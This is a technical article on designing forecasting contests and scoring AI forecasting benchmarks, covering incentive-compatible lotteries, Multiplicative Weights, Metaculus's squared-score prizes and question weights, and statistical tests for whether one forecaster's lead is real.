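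A second version finds better forecasters by running a separate lottery for every question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. Organisers can also rank all the forecasters by lotteries won. They must keep the draws secret until all the forecasts are in, so that nobody knows who is ahead.

This version guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if the questions are independent. An extra lottery win helps a forecaster most when the race is close, and if the questions share a cause, how close the race is depends on the outcomes. Suppose two forecasters face three questions that will all resolve the same way. One believes each event has a probability of 0.5, and her rival reports 0.9 on each. If the events don't happen, she is far ahead and one more win adds little. If they do, she is slightly behind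 and one more win matters much more. Reporting 0.56 on all three questions helps her in the second case, and it raises her overall chance of winning from 60.0% to 60.3%. Witkowski and colleagues suspected that the distortion would stay small when the questions are only mildly correlated, but they didn't prove it.

The other weakness is that the contest needs many questions to pick out the best forecaster reliably. Frongillo and colleagues describe a contest between one perfect forecaster and many who are always wrong. With 99 bad forecasters and 100 questions, the perfect one expects to win two lotteries, while each of the others expects to win about one. The luckiest of the 99 will usually win four or more, so the perfect forecaster usually loses.

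### Drawing the winner with Multiplicative Weights

Frongillo and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm from machine learning called Multiplicative Weights, which gives up exact honesty. Let Qᵢ be forecaster i's total score over all the questions, with 1 minus the Brier score on each. The organiser draws one winner, and forecaster i's chance is

exp(ηQᵢ) / (exp(ηQ₁) + … + exp(ηQₙ))

The parameter η (eta) sets how much the scores affect the draw. When η is zero, every forecaster has an equal chance of winning. As η grows, the draw gets closer to giving the prize to the forecaster with the highest score.

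A small η keeps people nearly honest because one answer can change a total by at most 1 point, which multiplies the forecaster's weight by at most e^η. Over that range the exponential curve is almost a straight line, so the report with the best chance of winning is close to the one with the best expected score. If the questions are independent, any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief is worse than some other report, whatever the rivals do.

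The later paper on correlated events by Frongillo and colleagues introduces *block correlation*. A set of questions is (b, c)-block correlated if each question has a block of at most b questions, including itself, and learning every outcome outside the block changes that question's probability by less than c. Links inside the block can be arbitrarily strong. Their example is a set of local elections, where a block contains the races in one state and c allows for the national swing that affects every race. A forecaster's best report is then within 4bη + c of their belief, provided η is below 1/(4b).

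The proof requires the block because linked questions act like one question with a larger η. Suppose η is 0.1, nine rivals answer 0.5 to everything, a tenth forecaster believes 0.8, and everyone is tied on the other questions. The tenth forecaster's best report is about 0.81 on one independent question, but 0.98 on thirty questions that will all resolve the same way.

### How many questions the guarantee needs

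The main theorem in the later paper sets η = ε/(80b). It says that the winner will probably be nearly the best forecaster if the number of questions is at least

400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε²

As in the earlier formula for honest forecasters, δ is the acceptable chance of a bad choice and ε is the acceptable gap in expected Brier score. The theorem also requires c to be at most ε/20.

With 10 forecasters, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and b = 1, the bound is

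400 × ln(1,600) / 0.01 ≈ 295,000 questions

Metaculus runs three AI forecasting tournaments a year with 300 to 500 questions each, so asking 295,000 questions would take between 200 and 330 years.

A gap of 0.1 is also a loose target. If every question has an answer with a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 0.5 is only 0.04 behind a perfect one and would count as a good choice. Either halving the gap to 0.05 or doubling the block size to two raises the requirement to 1.2 million questions.

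The 2021 paper gives comparable limits for the other designs when questions are independent. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1:

| Forecasters | Highest score wins, if everyone is honest anyway | Most event lotteries won | Multiplicative Weights, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 29,600 | 295,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 387,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5.6 million | 479,000 |

The event lottery needs fewer questions than Multiplicative Weights when there are few forecasters, but more when there are many, because the requirement for Multiplicative Weights grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters. All of these question counts are upper limits.

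Correlation between events raises the question counts in the last column. Frongillo and colleagues describe a series in which each outcome tends to repeat the one before. Suppose an index has a 60% chance of moving in the same direction as the day before. With a block of three days, learning what happened two days before and two days after can still move a day's probability by 4 points. (Their printed formula gives about 2 points, roughly the effect of learning only one of those outcomes.) The theorem allows only half a point when ε is 0.1. The block must be seven days long to meet that limit, and the bound is then about 14.5 million questions. When one coin flip sets the chance of every event, as in the earlier example with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, no number of questions is enough.

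Frongillo and colleagues don't know to what extent block correlation is necessary, so contests that fail the condition might still work. Their theorem also assumes that every forecaster believes the questions are linked no more strongly than b and c allow, and they point out that a badly misinformed entrant might not believe this. They suggest that asking questions in sequence could help, since forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can update on it. This removes only part of the difficulty, and it doesn't suit questions that take months to resolve.

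In a contest of ordinary length, the setting that the theorem requires makes the winner almost random. For b = 1 and ε = 0.1, η is 0.00125. A forecaster who is better than a rival by 0.05 a question, which is a large advantage, leads by 15 points after 300 questions. That multiplies the odds by

exp(0.00125 × 15) = 1.019

or about 2%. Against nine equal rivals, this forecaster's chance of winning is 10.2%, compared with 10% for a name drawn from a hat. A larger η gives more weight to skill but weakens the promise of honesty:

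| η | Chance that the better forecaster wins | Largest misreport the theorem allows, for independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | 10.2% | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 11.4% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.40 |

The last column gives the worst case, which is 0.40 for η at 0.1. In the example above with that setting, the best report on an independent question was only 0.01 away from the belief. An organiser with a few hundred questions could reasonably choose η near 0.1, but would be relying on the questions being nearly independent and on calculations like this one rather than on the theorem.

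### What Metaculus does

Metaculus divides its prize pools among many forecasters in proportion to a formula, with no lottery. The formula starts from the peer score, which on each question is

100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

If three people give an event probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and it happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. Peer scores on any question add up to zero. In ordinary tournaments, Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time the question is open, counting zero for any time without a forecast.

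Peer scores on their own keep honesty best, for the reason Kilgour and Gerchak's payments do. But Metaculus doesn't pay in proportion to them. Since March 2024, it has added up each forecaster's peer scores over the tournament, replaced negative totals with zero, and *squared* the result:

share of the pool = (total peer score)² / sum of everyone's squared totals

Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives the example of a $1,000 tournament in which five forecasters have total scores of 1,200, 600, 300, −600 and −1,500. The first three receive $762, $190 and $48. If the prize were split in proportion to the positive totals, they would receive $571, $286 and $143.

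Metaculus squares forecasters' total scores so that more of the prize pool goes to the best forecasters. Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that when the team tested proportional payment on past tournaments, everyone received a very small share of the pool. Squaring would have given an average of 21% to the best forecaster and 73% to the top ten. The previous formula gave the best forecaster 41% on average, and more than 90% in some tournaments.

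The team also considered making each share proportional to the exponential of the average peer score, which has the same form as Multiplicative Weights. The strongest setting they tried would have been equivalent to η = 0.1 in a 300-question tournament, although on log scores, which the theorem doesn't cover. They rejected the rule mainly because it gave latecomers too little. A good forecaster who joined halfway through would have received 3% of the prize they would have won over the full tournament, compared with 25% under squaring.

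Squaring rewards risk. For a forecaster whose total T stays positive,

E[T²] = (E[T])² + Var(T)

so the expected prize rises with the variance of the total as well as with its average. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, everyone else says 50%, and the sum of all the squared totals is roughly fixed. The best report depends on how many points the forecaster gets from the other questions:

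| Total from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 5,400 | 80.4% |
| 1,200 | 82% |
| 600 | 84% |
| 300 | 99.9% |

At a total of 300, a wrong answer at 99.9% wipes out the total, but the prize can't fall below zero, and the possible gain is worth more than the loss. The Metaculus FAQ acknowledges that the method is only "effectively proper for the top quartile of forecasters", if there are enough independent questions, and that people near zero might win "a tiny bit of money" by exaggerating. The calculation supports both claims. Someone with a total of 300 receives about 0.3% of what someone with 5,400 receives, so there is little to gain by exaggerating.

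Linked questions are a more serious problem. Suppose the same forecaster has 1,200 points from other questions and believes each of thirty questions has an 80% chance of resolving yes, and that all thirty will resolve the same way. Reporting 99.9% instead of 80% on all thirty lowers the expected points from those questions from about +580 to −2,070, but raises the expected squared total by more than half. This is one reason Metaculus gives less weight to questions it considers highly correlated.

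In the spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, according to results published by Metaculus, 173 bots competed for a $50,000 pool on 297 scored questions. The winner scored 5,442 points, 45% more than the 3,750 of the bot in tenth place, and the formula made its share of the pool 2.1 times as large. A single prize would have gone entirely to the winner, although it averaged 18.9 points a question (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6) and the runner-up averaged 18.3. Under the formula, a small change in score makes only a small change in the prize, so the leaders had little reason to gamble on overtaking each other.

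A proper score doesn't prevent all gaming. In the same tournament, a few bots answered numerical questions with forecasts made of narrow spikes on whole numbers, which earned extra points whenever the answer had to be a whole number. Those forecasts may have been honest, but human forecasters draw their curves by hand and couldn't easily match them. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts the question to a format with a list of possible answers.

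### One entry each, and no copying

None of these guarantees covers a person who enters more than once. If ten people make identical forecasts in an event lottery and one of them submits ten copies, that person holds ten of the nineteen entries and wins 53% of the time. Multiplicative Weights has the same weakness. Under Metaculus' formula, a negative total carries no penalty, so someone could also bet on one candidate with one account and on the other candidate with a second, and collect on whichever was right.

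Metaculus (2025) allows one entry per competition, voids all the entries of anyone who submits more, and bans teams and shared accounts unless a competition's own rules permit them. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user one prize-eligible bot. These rules work only if the organiser can tell that two accounts belong to the same person. Contests with small prizes and easy registration are the most exposed to duplicate accounts. Proportional cash payments don't remove the problem, because a second account that copies a good forecast earns a second payment.

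Another problem is that forecasters can earn a good peer score by copying the crowd, because the crowd's forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It can also give the hidden period more weight, sometimes making it count for half or all of a question's coverage, which measures how long a forecaster had a forecast in place.

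In the bot tournament, each question stayed open for an hour and a half, and only the forecast standing when it closed counted. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the scored questions. They had three days, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so their ten sets of answers weren't independent.

Hiding the forecasts on one site doesn't stop anyone from copying a betting market or another forecasting site that covers the same event. An organiser who wants independent judgements therefore has to write some questions that nobody else is asking.

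## Weighting related questions and testing whether a difference is real

A contest needs enough independent questions to identify good forecasters, and most contests have fewer than their question count suggests. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with Clade I mpox, a strain of the mpox virus, before 1 January 2025. Many answers would be yes if the outbreak spread, and most would be no if it stayed contained. Someone who judged the outbreak correctly would do well on nearly all 15 questions, but would have shown good judgement mainly about one event. The set is still worth more than a single question, because forecasters also have to work out which countries are most exposed.

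### How many questions a group is worth

Any comparison between two forecasters starts from the difference between their scores on each question. Suppose a group has n questions, the score differences all have the same variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The average difference over the group then has variance

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With m independent questions, the variance would be s²/m. The two are equal when

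m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of questions. Fifteen questions count as 15 if r is 0, as about 4 if r is 0.2, and as 1 if r is 1. Each question added to a group helps less than the last, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. The formula comes from survey sampling. Qiu (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the noise in AI benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*.

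Here r is the correlation between score differences, which can be very different from the correlation between outcomes. If two forecasters give probabilities a and b, and x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, their Brier scores differ by

(a − x)² − (b − x)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)x

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the first forecaster gives a higher probability than the second on both questions, the two score differences have the same correlation as the outcomes. If the first forecaster is higher on one question and lower on the other, the correlation has the opposite sign. The same holds for the log score.

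Suppose the 15 mpox outcomes are equally likely and any two have a correlation of 0.5. If one forecaster's probabilities are 10 points higher than the other's for every country, the comparison is only as precise as one with 1.9 independent questions. If they are 10 points higher for eight countries and 10 points lower for seven, most of the shared luck cancels, and the comparison is as precise as one with 28 independent questions. A shared cause therefore reduces precision most when the forecasters disagree about the cause itself. Each pair of forecasters has its own r, so a leaderboard that gives each question a single weight has to use a compromise value.

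### Metaculus' weights

For a group of N logically related questions, such as "will X be greater than 1?" and "will X be greater than 2?", Metaculus proposed giving each question the weight

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

For the 15 mpox questions, this weight would be 4/16, or 0.25 each, for a total of 3.75. The effective-number formula gives the same total if r is about 0.21.

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Weight of the group | r that gives the same total | Effective number if r is always 0.214 |
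|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 | 2.90 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 3.75 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 | 4.42 |

The rule treats a pair of related questions as almost a single question and assumes that questions in larger groups are less closely related. That may be true of many real groups, but the rule uses a convenient curve that isn't based on measurement.

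Metaculus' example of a large group is 64 questions, one on each team's chance of winning the college basketball championship, with a total weight of about six. Since only one team can win, the outcomes have a slight negative correlation. Using that correlation as r would count the group as more than 64 questions, even though every score in it depends on one result. An organiser can avoid the problem by asking one question with 64 possible answers.

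Metaculus proposed a weight of 1/2 for a question it asks a second time, 1/3 for a third time, and so on, partly because forecasters can by then see what others predicted the first time. For questions that are merely similar, such as Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's approval ratings on the same date, it relied on judgement.

Weights also make the comparison more precise. Suppose a contest has 35 unrelated questions and the 15 on mpox, with r at 0.214. If the organiser counts all 50 equally, the average score difference has a standard error (the typical amount it would vary from one set of questions to another) of 0.195s. An analyst who wrongly treated the questions as independent would calculate 0.141s. Giving each mpox question a weight of 0.25 reduces the true standard error to 0.161s. The ordinary formula then gives the same result if the analyst replaces 50 with the total weight, 38.75.

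### Fixing the weights before anyone forecasts

A weighted total of proper scores stays proper if the organiser fixes the weights in advance, because forecasters can't change them. The total is no longer proper if the weights depend on the outcomes or the forecasts.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that mpox spreads. If it does, each country has a 50% chance of a case, and if it doesn't, no country has one. The honest forecast for each country is 20%. After the deadline, the organiser gives every question full weight if the answers vary, but a weight of 0.25 if all the answers are no, reasoning that such questions were really one question. The expected Brier score for a report p is then

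0.2(1 − p)² + 0.2p² + 0.6 × 0.25p²

which is lowest at 36%. Forecasters gain by overstating the risk because their errors count for less when nothing happens.

Weights that depend on the forecasts are also a problem, because forecasters can change them by misreporting. Suppose the organiser treats two questions as duplicates, and halves their weights, whenever a forecaster gives both the same probability. Someone who believes 70% on both, and expects 20 peer points from each, would expect 20 points in total for reporting honestly. Reporting 69% and 71% instead lowers the expected score by about 0.02 points per question but avoids the halving, so the expected total is almost 40.

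Assigning weights late does less harm if forecasters didn't expect it, but it lets the analyst choose the weighting that produces the preferred winner. Metaculus makes this point about its own method, which it described in September 2024 while a tournament for AI bots was still running. It planned to assign weights at launch from the next tournament. It now shows any weight other than 1 on the question's page, multiplies each peer score by the question's weight, and ranks entrants by the total.

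The weights changed the 2024 leaderboard a lot. A simple bot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 13th to 6th, largely because it had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as 1.5 questions. A bot by a Metaculus employee fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took such large moves as a sign of how much noise remained. By spring 2026 the effect was much smaller. When Metaculus recalculated that season's leaderboard without weights, the top ten bots were the same, and only those in 8th and 10th place swapped.

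### Paired differences

The next step is to test whether the gap between two forecasters is larger than luck would produce. The test should use the difference between their scores on each question, not their two separate averages. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.01, 0.36 and 0.16 on three questions and another has 0.04, 0.42 and 0.21. The scores vary widely because some questions are harder than others, but the first forecaster is better by between 0.03 and 0.06 on every question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for how much precision is gained by pairing scores this way. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated gap.

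Pairing limits the comparison to questions that both forecasters answered. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) argues for pairing because models don't fail to answer at random, so filling the gaps with 0.5 or the model's average would bias the result. But pairing can change rankings a great deal. In 2024 one Metaculus bot ranked 40th among the bots and first in the comparison with human professionals. It had lost 383 points by giving 1% to an event that happened, but the comparison with professionals excluded that question because they hadn't answered it.

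Analysts should also leave questions that resolve early out of the scoring until their scheduled date. Metaculus gives the example of a ten-year contest with 100 questions of the form "will this happen before 2034?", each with a true chance of 20%. After a year, about two have resolved, both yes. A forecaster who said 50% throughout is ahead of one who correctly said 20%, and will probably stay ahead until the remaining questions resolve no at the end. Weighting the questions or adding more of them would not fix this.

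### The weighted t-test

Metaculus tests a set of weighted differences as follows:

1. Take the weighted average of the differences.
2. Divide their weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight. This gives the standard error.
3. Look up the critical value in a t table, using the total weight minus one as the degrees of freedom. It is about 2 for large sets and 2.78 for a total weight of 5.
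4. Multiply the standard error by the critical value, and add and subtract the result from the average. This gives the 95% confidence interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard.

In the last quarter of 2024, the best bot trailed the median of ten professionals by 8.9 points a question, on questions with a total weight of 96. Metaculus reports an interval of −18.8 to 1, so the gap was not quite statistically significant. But it was not small, since someone who randomly says 30% or 70% when the true chance is always 50% trails a perfect forecaster by about 9 points. One reader commented that at first glance they took "not with statistical significance" to mean that the bots were almost as good.

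That interval implies a standard deviation of about 49 points per question. A contest would need a total weight of about 240 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8.9 points, and about 2,100 for a gap of 3 points.

The t-test assumes that the average difference roughly follows a bell curve, and log scores can violate this assumption because they have much longer tails. In the 2024 comparison, the bot lost 197 points on whether Miami's coldest temperature in December would stay above Anchorage's warmest, and gained 195 on a question about drought in Alabama. An analyst can spot the problem by plotting the differences, or by dropping the largest one and checking whether the conclusion still holds. In early 2025, Metaculus gave no confidence intervals for its 24 multiple-choice and 20 numerical questions because there were too few to check the assumption.

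### Resampling questions

The bootstrap estimates the interval without assuming a bell curve. It draws questions at random from the real set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, then calculates the average difference. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the weighted version that Metaculus tried, the chance of drawing a question is proportional to its weight, and the number of draws equals the total weight.

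Metaculus found the t-test more cautious than the bootstrap, the opposite of what it expected. For one bot, the t-test gave an interval of −14 to 28 and the bootstrap gave −8 to 20. For a bot with a total weight of only 5, the t-test gave −115 to 130 and the bootstrap gave −4 to 10. A handful of questions can't show how bad the worst case might be, and if all the observed differences are positive, every resampled average will be positive too. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method.

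A bootstrap that draws questions one at a time also breaks up related groups, so the 15 mpox questions count as 15 separate pieces of evidence. Weights compensate for this only if they are roughly right.

### Resampling whole groups

An analyst who doesn't trust the weights can draw whole groups instead. All 15 mpox questions then enter the new set together or stay out together, so the resampled averages vary as much as the outbreak makes them. Miller gives a formula that does the same job without simulation:

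standard error = (1/n) × √(T₁² + T₂² + …)

where each T is the sum, over one group, of how far the differences lie from the overall average. If the differences in a group tend to have the same sign, its T is large. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the grouped standard error of one model's score was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test it was only 10% larger.

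Questions can also be related across time. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) draws blocks of ten consecutive dates because similar weather often lasts for days. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) uses data in which each market appears at many times and many markets appear at the same time. It resamples whole markets and, separately, whole timestamps.

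Resampling whole groups fails when there are few groups. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 maths problems from a large pool and checked how often a 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool. When the 100 problems were variants of 10 templates, ordinary intervals contained it 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%. Qiu also drew 40 programming tasks from a benchmark based on 12 software projects. When the tasks came from two projects, resampling whole projects gave intervals that contained the whole benchmark's score 53% of the time. With one project the figure was 0%, because every resampled set was identical. A suspiciously narrow or zero-width interval is a sign of this problem.

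Qiu estimates r from earlier data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of questions in each group. For the maths problems r was 0.74, so the intervals became 2.77 times as wide. Across the concentrated sets, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For the programming tasks, the public results of ten earlier systems were enough to estimate r. A contest organiser could do the same with score differences from past tournaments, though past correlations may be a poor guide to new ones. The method worked less well for a more complicated score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For that score, the widened intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time.

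### Separate forecast periods

If every question depends on one event, there is only one group and nothing to resample. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods that don't overlap, and they stress that the forecast dates must differ as well as the outcome dates. Suppose an AI system makes all its forecasts in September 2024 for questions that resolve in three different quarters of 2025. The 2024 US presidential election affects all three quarters, so they are effectively one test. If the system instead forecasts from September 2022, September 2023 and September 2024, the unknown result of that election will matter mostly in the last period.

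Adding new periods also makes it harder to win by gambling on a shared cause. In the earlier example, one coin flip sets every event's chance at 1/4 or 3/4, and someone who always reports 3/4 has an even chance of beating an honest forecaster. With a new flip in each period, the chance of winning this way falls to 25% over two periods and about 9% over eight.

The analyst can then average the score differences within each period and run a t-test on the averages. A forecaster can win most periods and still not pass this test. Suppose a forecaster beats a rival by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02 Brier points in four periods and loses by 0.01 in a fifth. The average lead is 0.014, but the 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.033, which includes zero. Consistent results can be persuasive even when single periods are not. The bots trailed the professionals in all five comparisons that Metaculus lists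 from 2024 to spring 2026, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two sides were equal. The teams and question types changed over that time, so these aren't five repeats of one experiment.

A live contest takes years to cover many periods. Testing on past events is faster, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. An event like the COVID-19 pandemic can also affect almost every question in several periods, and choosing dates in advance can't rule that out.

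### Testing many forecasters at once

If 100 people each toss a fair coin five times, about three will get five heads. Likewise, a leaderboard with hundreds of entrants will show some statistically significant winners who have no skill. Metaculus avoids this by choosing its bot team on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then comparing the team with the professionals once, on the questions both answered.

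Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters on ForecastBench against the market prices they had seen. Two beat the prices by the usual standard of statistical significance. About 90 were close enough to the market that their true advantage could have been zero, and roughly two of those would meet that standard by luck alone. After a standard correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 had demonstrably beaten the market. Dominus resampled questions individually, so if some questions share causes, the evidence for the two is even weaker.

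### Deciding which questions belong together

All these methods need someone to decide which questions share a cause, and Metaculus concedes that reasonable people may disagree about this. A question about petrol prices could belong with inflation, with a war in the Middle East or with the president's approval rating. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) resamples either whole events or single markets, depending on the score, and the choice matters whenever one event has several markets. Groups that are too small make the intervals too narrow, while very large groups leave too few to resample.

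The data alone can't show whether the questions in a group share a common source. Qiu grouped 500 maths problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula predicted noise of 3.14 times the baseline, close to the measured 2.87. Yet the problems in a group had no common source. The extra noise came from how many hard problems each draw included by chance, and it disappeared when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed. Similarly, a group of questions labelled "economy" may have a high r only because one forecaster is better at economics. In that case, the questions need a balanced mix of topics rather than a lower weight.

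An organiser can reduce the role of judgement by choosing less related questions. In early 2025 Metaculus picked the professionals' questions by hand to cover different themes and avoid linked outcomes, and gave each a weight of 1. If the set is already fixed, the analyst can choose two or three plausible groupings before looking at the scores and run the test under each. If the winner changes with the grouping, the analyst can't conclude from the contest which forecaster is better.

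## What AI forecasting benchmarks reward

Live benchmarks test AI models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. Three of the best known, ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and Metaculus' FutureEval, each score individual questions with a proper scoring rule. How much a model gains by skipping questions or copying a market also depends on whether it is given the market's price, how the benchmark handles missing answers, and what the benchmark subtracts from the score.

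### ForecastBench: the Brier score minus the market's

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which asks 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and betting markets, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other half, the "dataset questions", from templates and public data. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent average.

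Models released a year apart answer different questions, so a plain average would favour whichever model got the easier set. On market questions, ForecastBench therefore subtracts the Brier score of the market price m on the day forecasts are due:

adjusted score = (p − x)² − (m − x)²

Suppose an event happens after the market gave it 0.9 and a model gave it 0.8. The model's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.03, slightly worse than the market. If the market had given it 0.4 and the model 0.5, the adjusted score would be 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, much better than the market. The model can't change the market's forecast, so it still gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them.

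The leaderboard averages the market and dataset scores with equal weight, so a few questions can count for a lot. Dominus points out that the human experts' 57 resolved market questions carry as much weight as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a "Brier Index" instead of the Brier score:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

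The index gives 50 to a forecaster who always answers 50% and 100 to one with perfect foresight. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, so someone who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. With ten independent questions at 70% each, the best report is very close to 70%, but if all ten always resolve the same way, it is 100% again. FRI takes the square root only after averaging, so the index ranks models in the same order as their Brier scores.

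The index can also move when no forecast has changed. To calculate it for market questions, FRI adds the markets' average Brier score back to each adjusted score. That average rose during 2026, so the experts' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. Readers can therefore compare two entries' indexes only on the same day.

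### What copying and skipping earn on ForecastBench

Models on the main leaderboard see each market's price from about ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the best-ranked model. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Models can score well by copying the market price. Dominus calculated that a model submitting the price in its prompt would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better. When FRI ran its own simple models on the same questions, their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. So the price accounted for nearly all of their apparent skill, and they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged.

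A high score on market questions is therefore little evidence of forecasting skill unless it is clearly above the copier's score. FRI also keeps a second leaderboard for models that get no prices or tools. This leaderboard measures independent skill better, but Dominus reports that FRI plans to retire it.

A model gains nothing by skipping questions. An entry must cover 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark scores any missing forecast as 0.5. If a model's probability for a question is 0.9, leaving it blank worsens the expected Brier score by (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16. If its probability is 0.5, leaving the question blank doesn't change the score.

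Even without the coverage rule, answering only easy questions wouldn't help much, because there is almost no room to beat a market forecast of 0.98 that turns out right. Dominus found that the adjustment goes too far. When the market's score on a question is worse by one Brier point, the average entry's score is worse by only about two thirds of a point, so most entries look better on questions that are hard for the market. An entry that could choose its questions would do best on those.

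ForecastBench no longer scores links between questions. Its original design (2025) included 500 pairs of questions in each round of 1,000, and these pairs accounted for about 9,000 of a model's 11,250 forecasts. Current rounds have only the 500 separate questions. A model that accounts for how two conflicts affect each other gets the same score as one that treats them as independent, if both give the same probability for each question.

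The choice of questions also affects what a benchmark rewards. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count in which 3,220 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from one database of armed conflict and protest. The templates ask much the same thing about many countries. A model can gain a lot on such questions by learning how often the number of events exceeds its recent average, which has little to do with judging a new political crisis.

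### Prophet Arena: Brier scores and market returns

Prophet Arena takes its questions from betting markets and adds 20 events a day. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" contains a yes-or-no market for each team. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which introduced the benchmark, covers 1,367 events with 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event.

Every model gets the same news summaries and the latest market prices, then gives a probability for every market in the event. The benchmark reports Brier scores, calibration and market returns, which measure how much money someone would make by betting on the model's forecasts. It also scores the market price as if it were another forecaster.

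A model that copies market prices gets the market's Brier score, which is hard to beat. But it earns no return, because a bettor who agrees with every price has no reason to bet.

In the simplest version of a return, a bettor spends $1 on each contract priced below the model's forecast probability. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the bettor buys it whether the forecast is 62% or 99%. This measure therefore rewards being on the right side of the price and gives no reason to report the exact belief.

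Betting returns can reward skill that barely changes the Brier score. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents and the event's true chance is 3%. One dollar buys 50 contracts, which pay $1.50 on average, for an expected profit of 50%. Forecasting 3% instead of 2% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. But returns are noisy, since the bettor loses the whole dollar 97% of the time.

The benchmark schedules the forecasts and asks for every market in an event, so models can't pick easy events or skip hard ones. A plain Brier average would reward them for doing so. In a league of 30 equal teams, for example, giving each team a 1/30 chance of winning gets an average Brier score of 0.032 without any knowledge, because 29 of the 30 answers are no.

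Prophet Arena doesn't score the relationships between outcomes either. Only one team can win the championship, but the benchmark scores the forecasts for the 30 teams separately. A model whose probabilities add up to 1.3 gets no penalty beyond the points that incoherent forecasts always lose under the Brier score. The benchmark also has no forecasts of the chance that two events both happen.

### FutureEval: adding up peer scores

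Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) combines a leaderboard of AI models that all use the same fixed prompt, tournaments for bots that developers build, and comparisons with people. The main tournament ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, which compare each bot's log score with the other bots' average.

A skipped question adds zero, the average peer score, to a bot's total, so skipping lowers a strong bot's total and raises a weak one's. The winner in spring 2026 averaged 18.9 points a question, so skipping one would have lowered its total by about that much. A bot that expects to score −10 on a question gets a higher total by skipping it, even though its forecast might have been honest and useful.

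Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. In spring 2026, two bots had top-five averages, but they answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions and finished 41st and 21st. If Metaculus ranked by average, bots would do best to answer only the questions on which they had the largest advantage.

A bot earns few points on easy questions because the other bots get them right too. If the other bots forecast 98% and one bot correctly forecasts 99%, it gains about 1 point when the event happens. If the others forecast 50% and the bot correctly forecasts 70%, it gains about 8 points on average. The scoring therefore gives developers a reason to work on questions where the other bots are wrong.

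Copying a betting market's price earns points whenever the price is better than the average bot's forecast. The price would often be better in the spring tournament, which had 173 bots of very mixed quality.

FutureEval also scores each question separately. Metaculus gives linked questions less weight, but a bot gets no credit for knowing how they are linked.

| | ForecastBench | Prophet Arena | FutureEval bot tournament |
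|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Brier score minus the question's difficulty | Brier score and market returns | Sum of peer scores |
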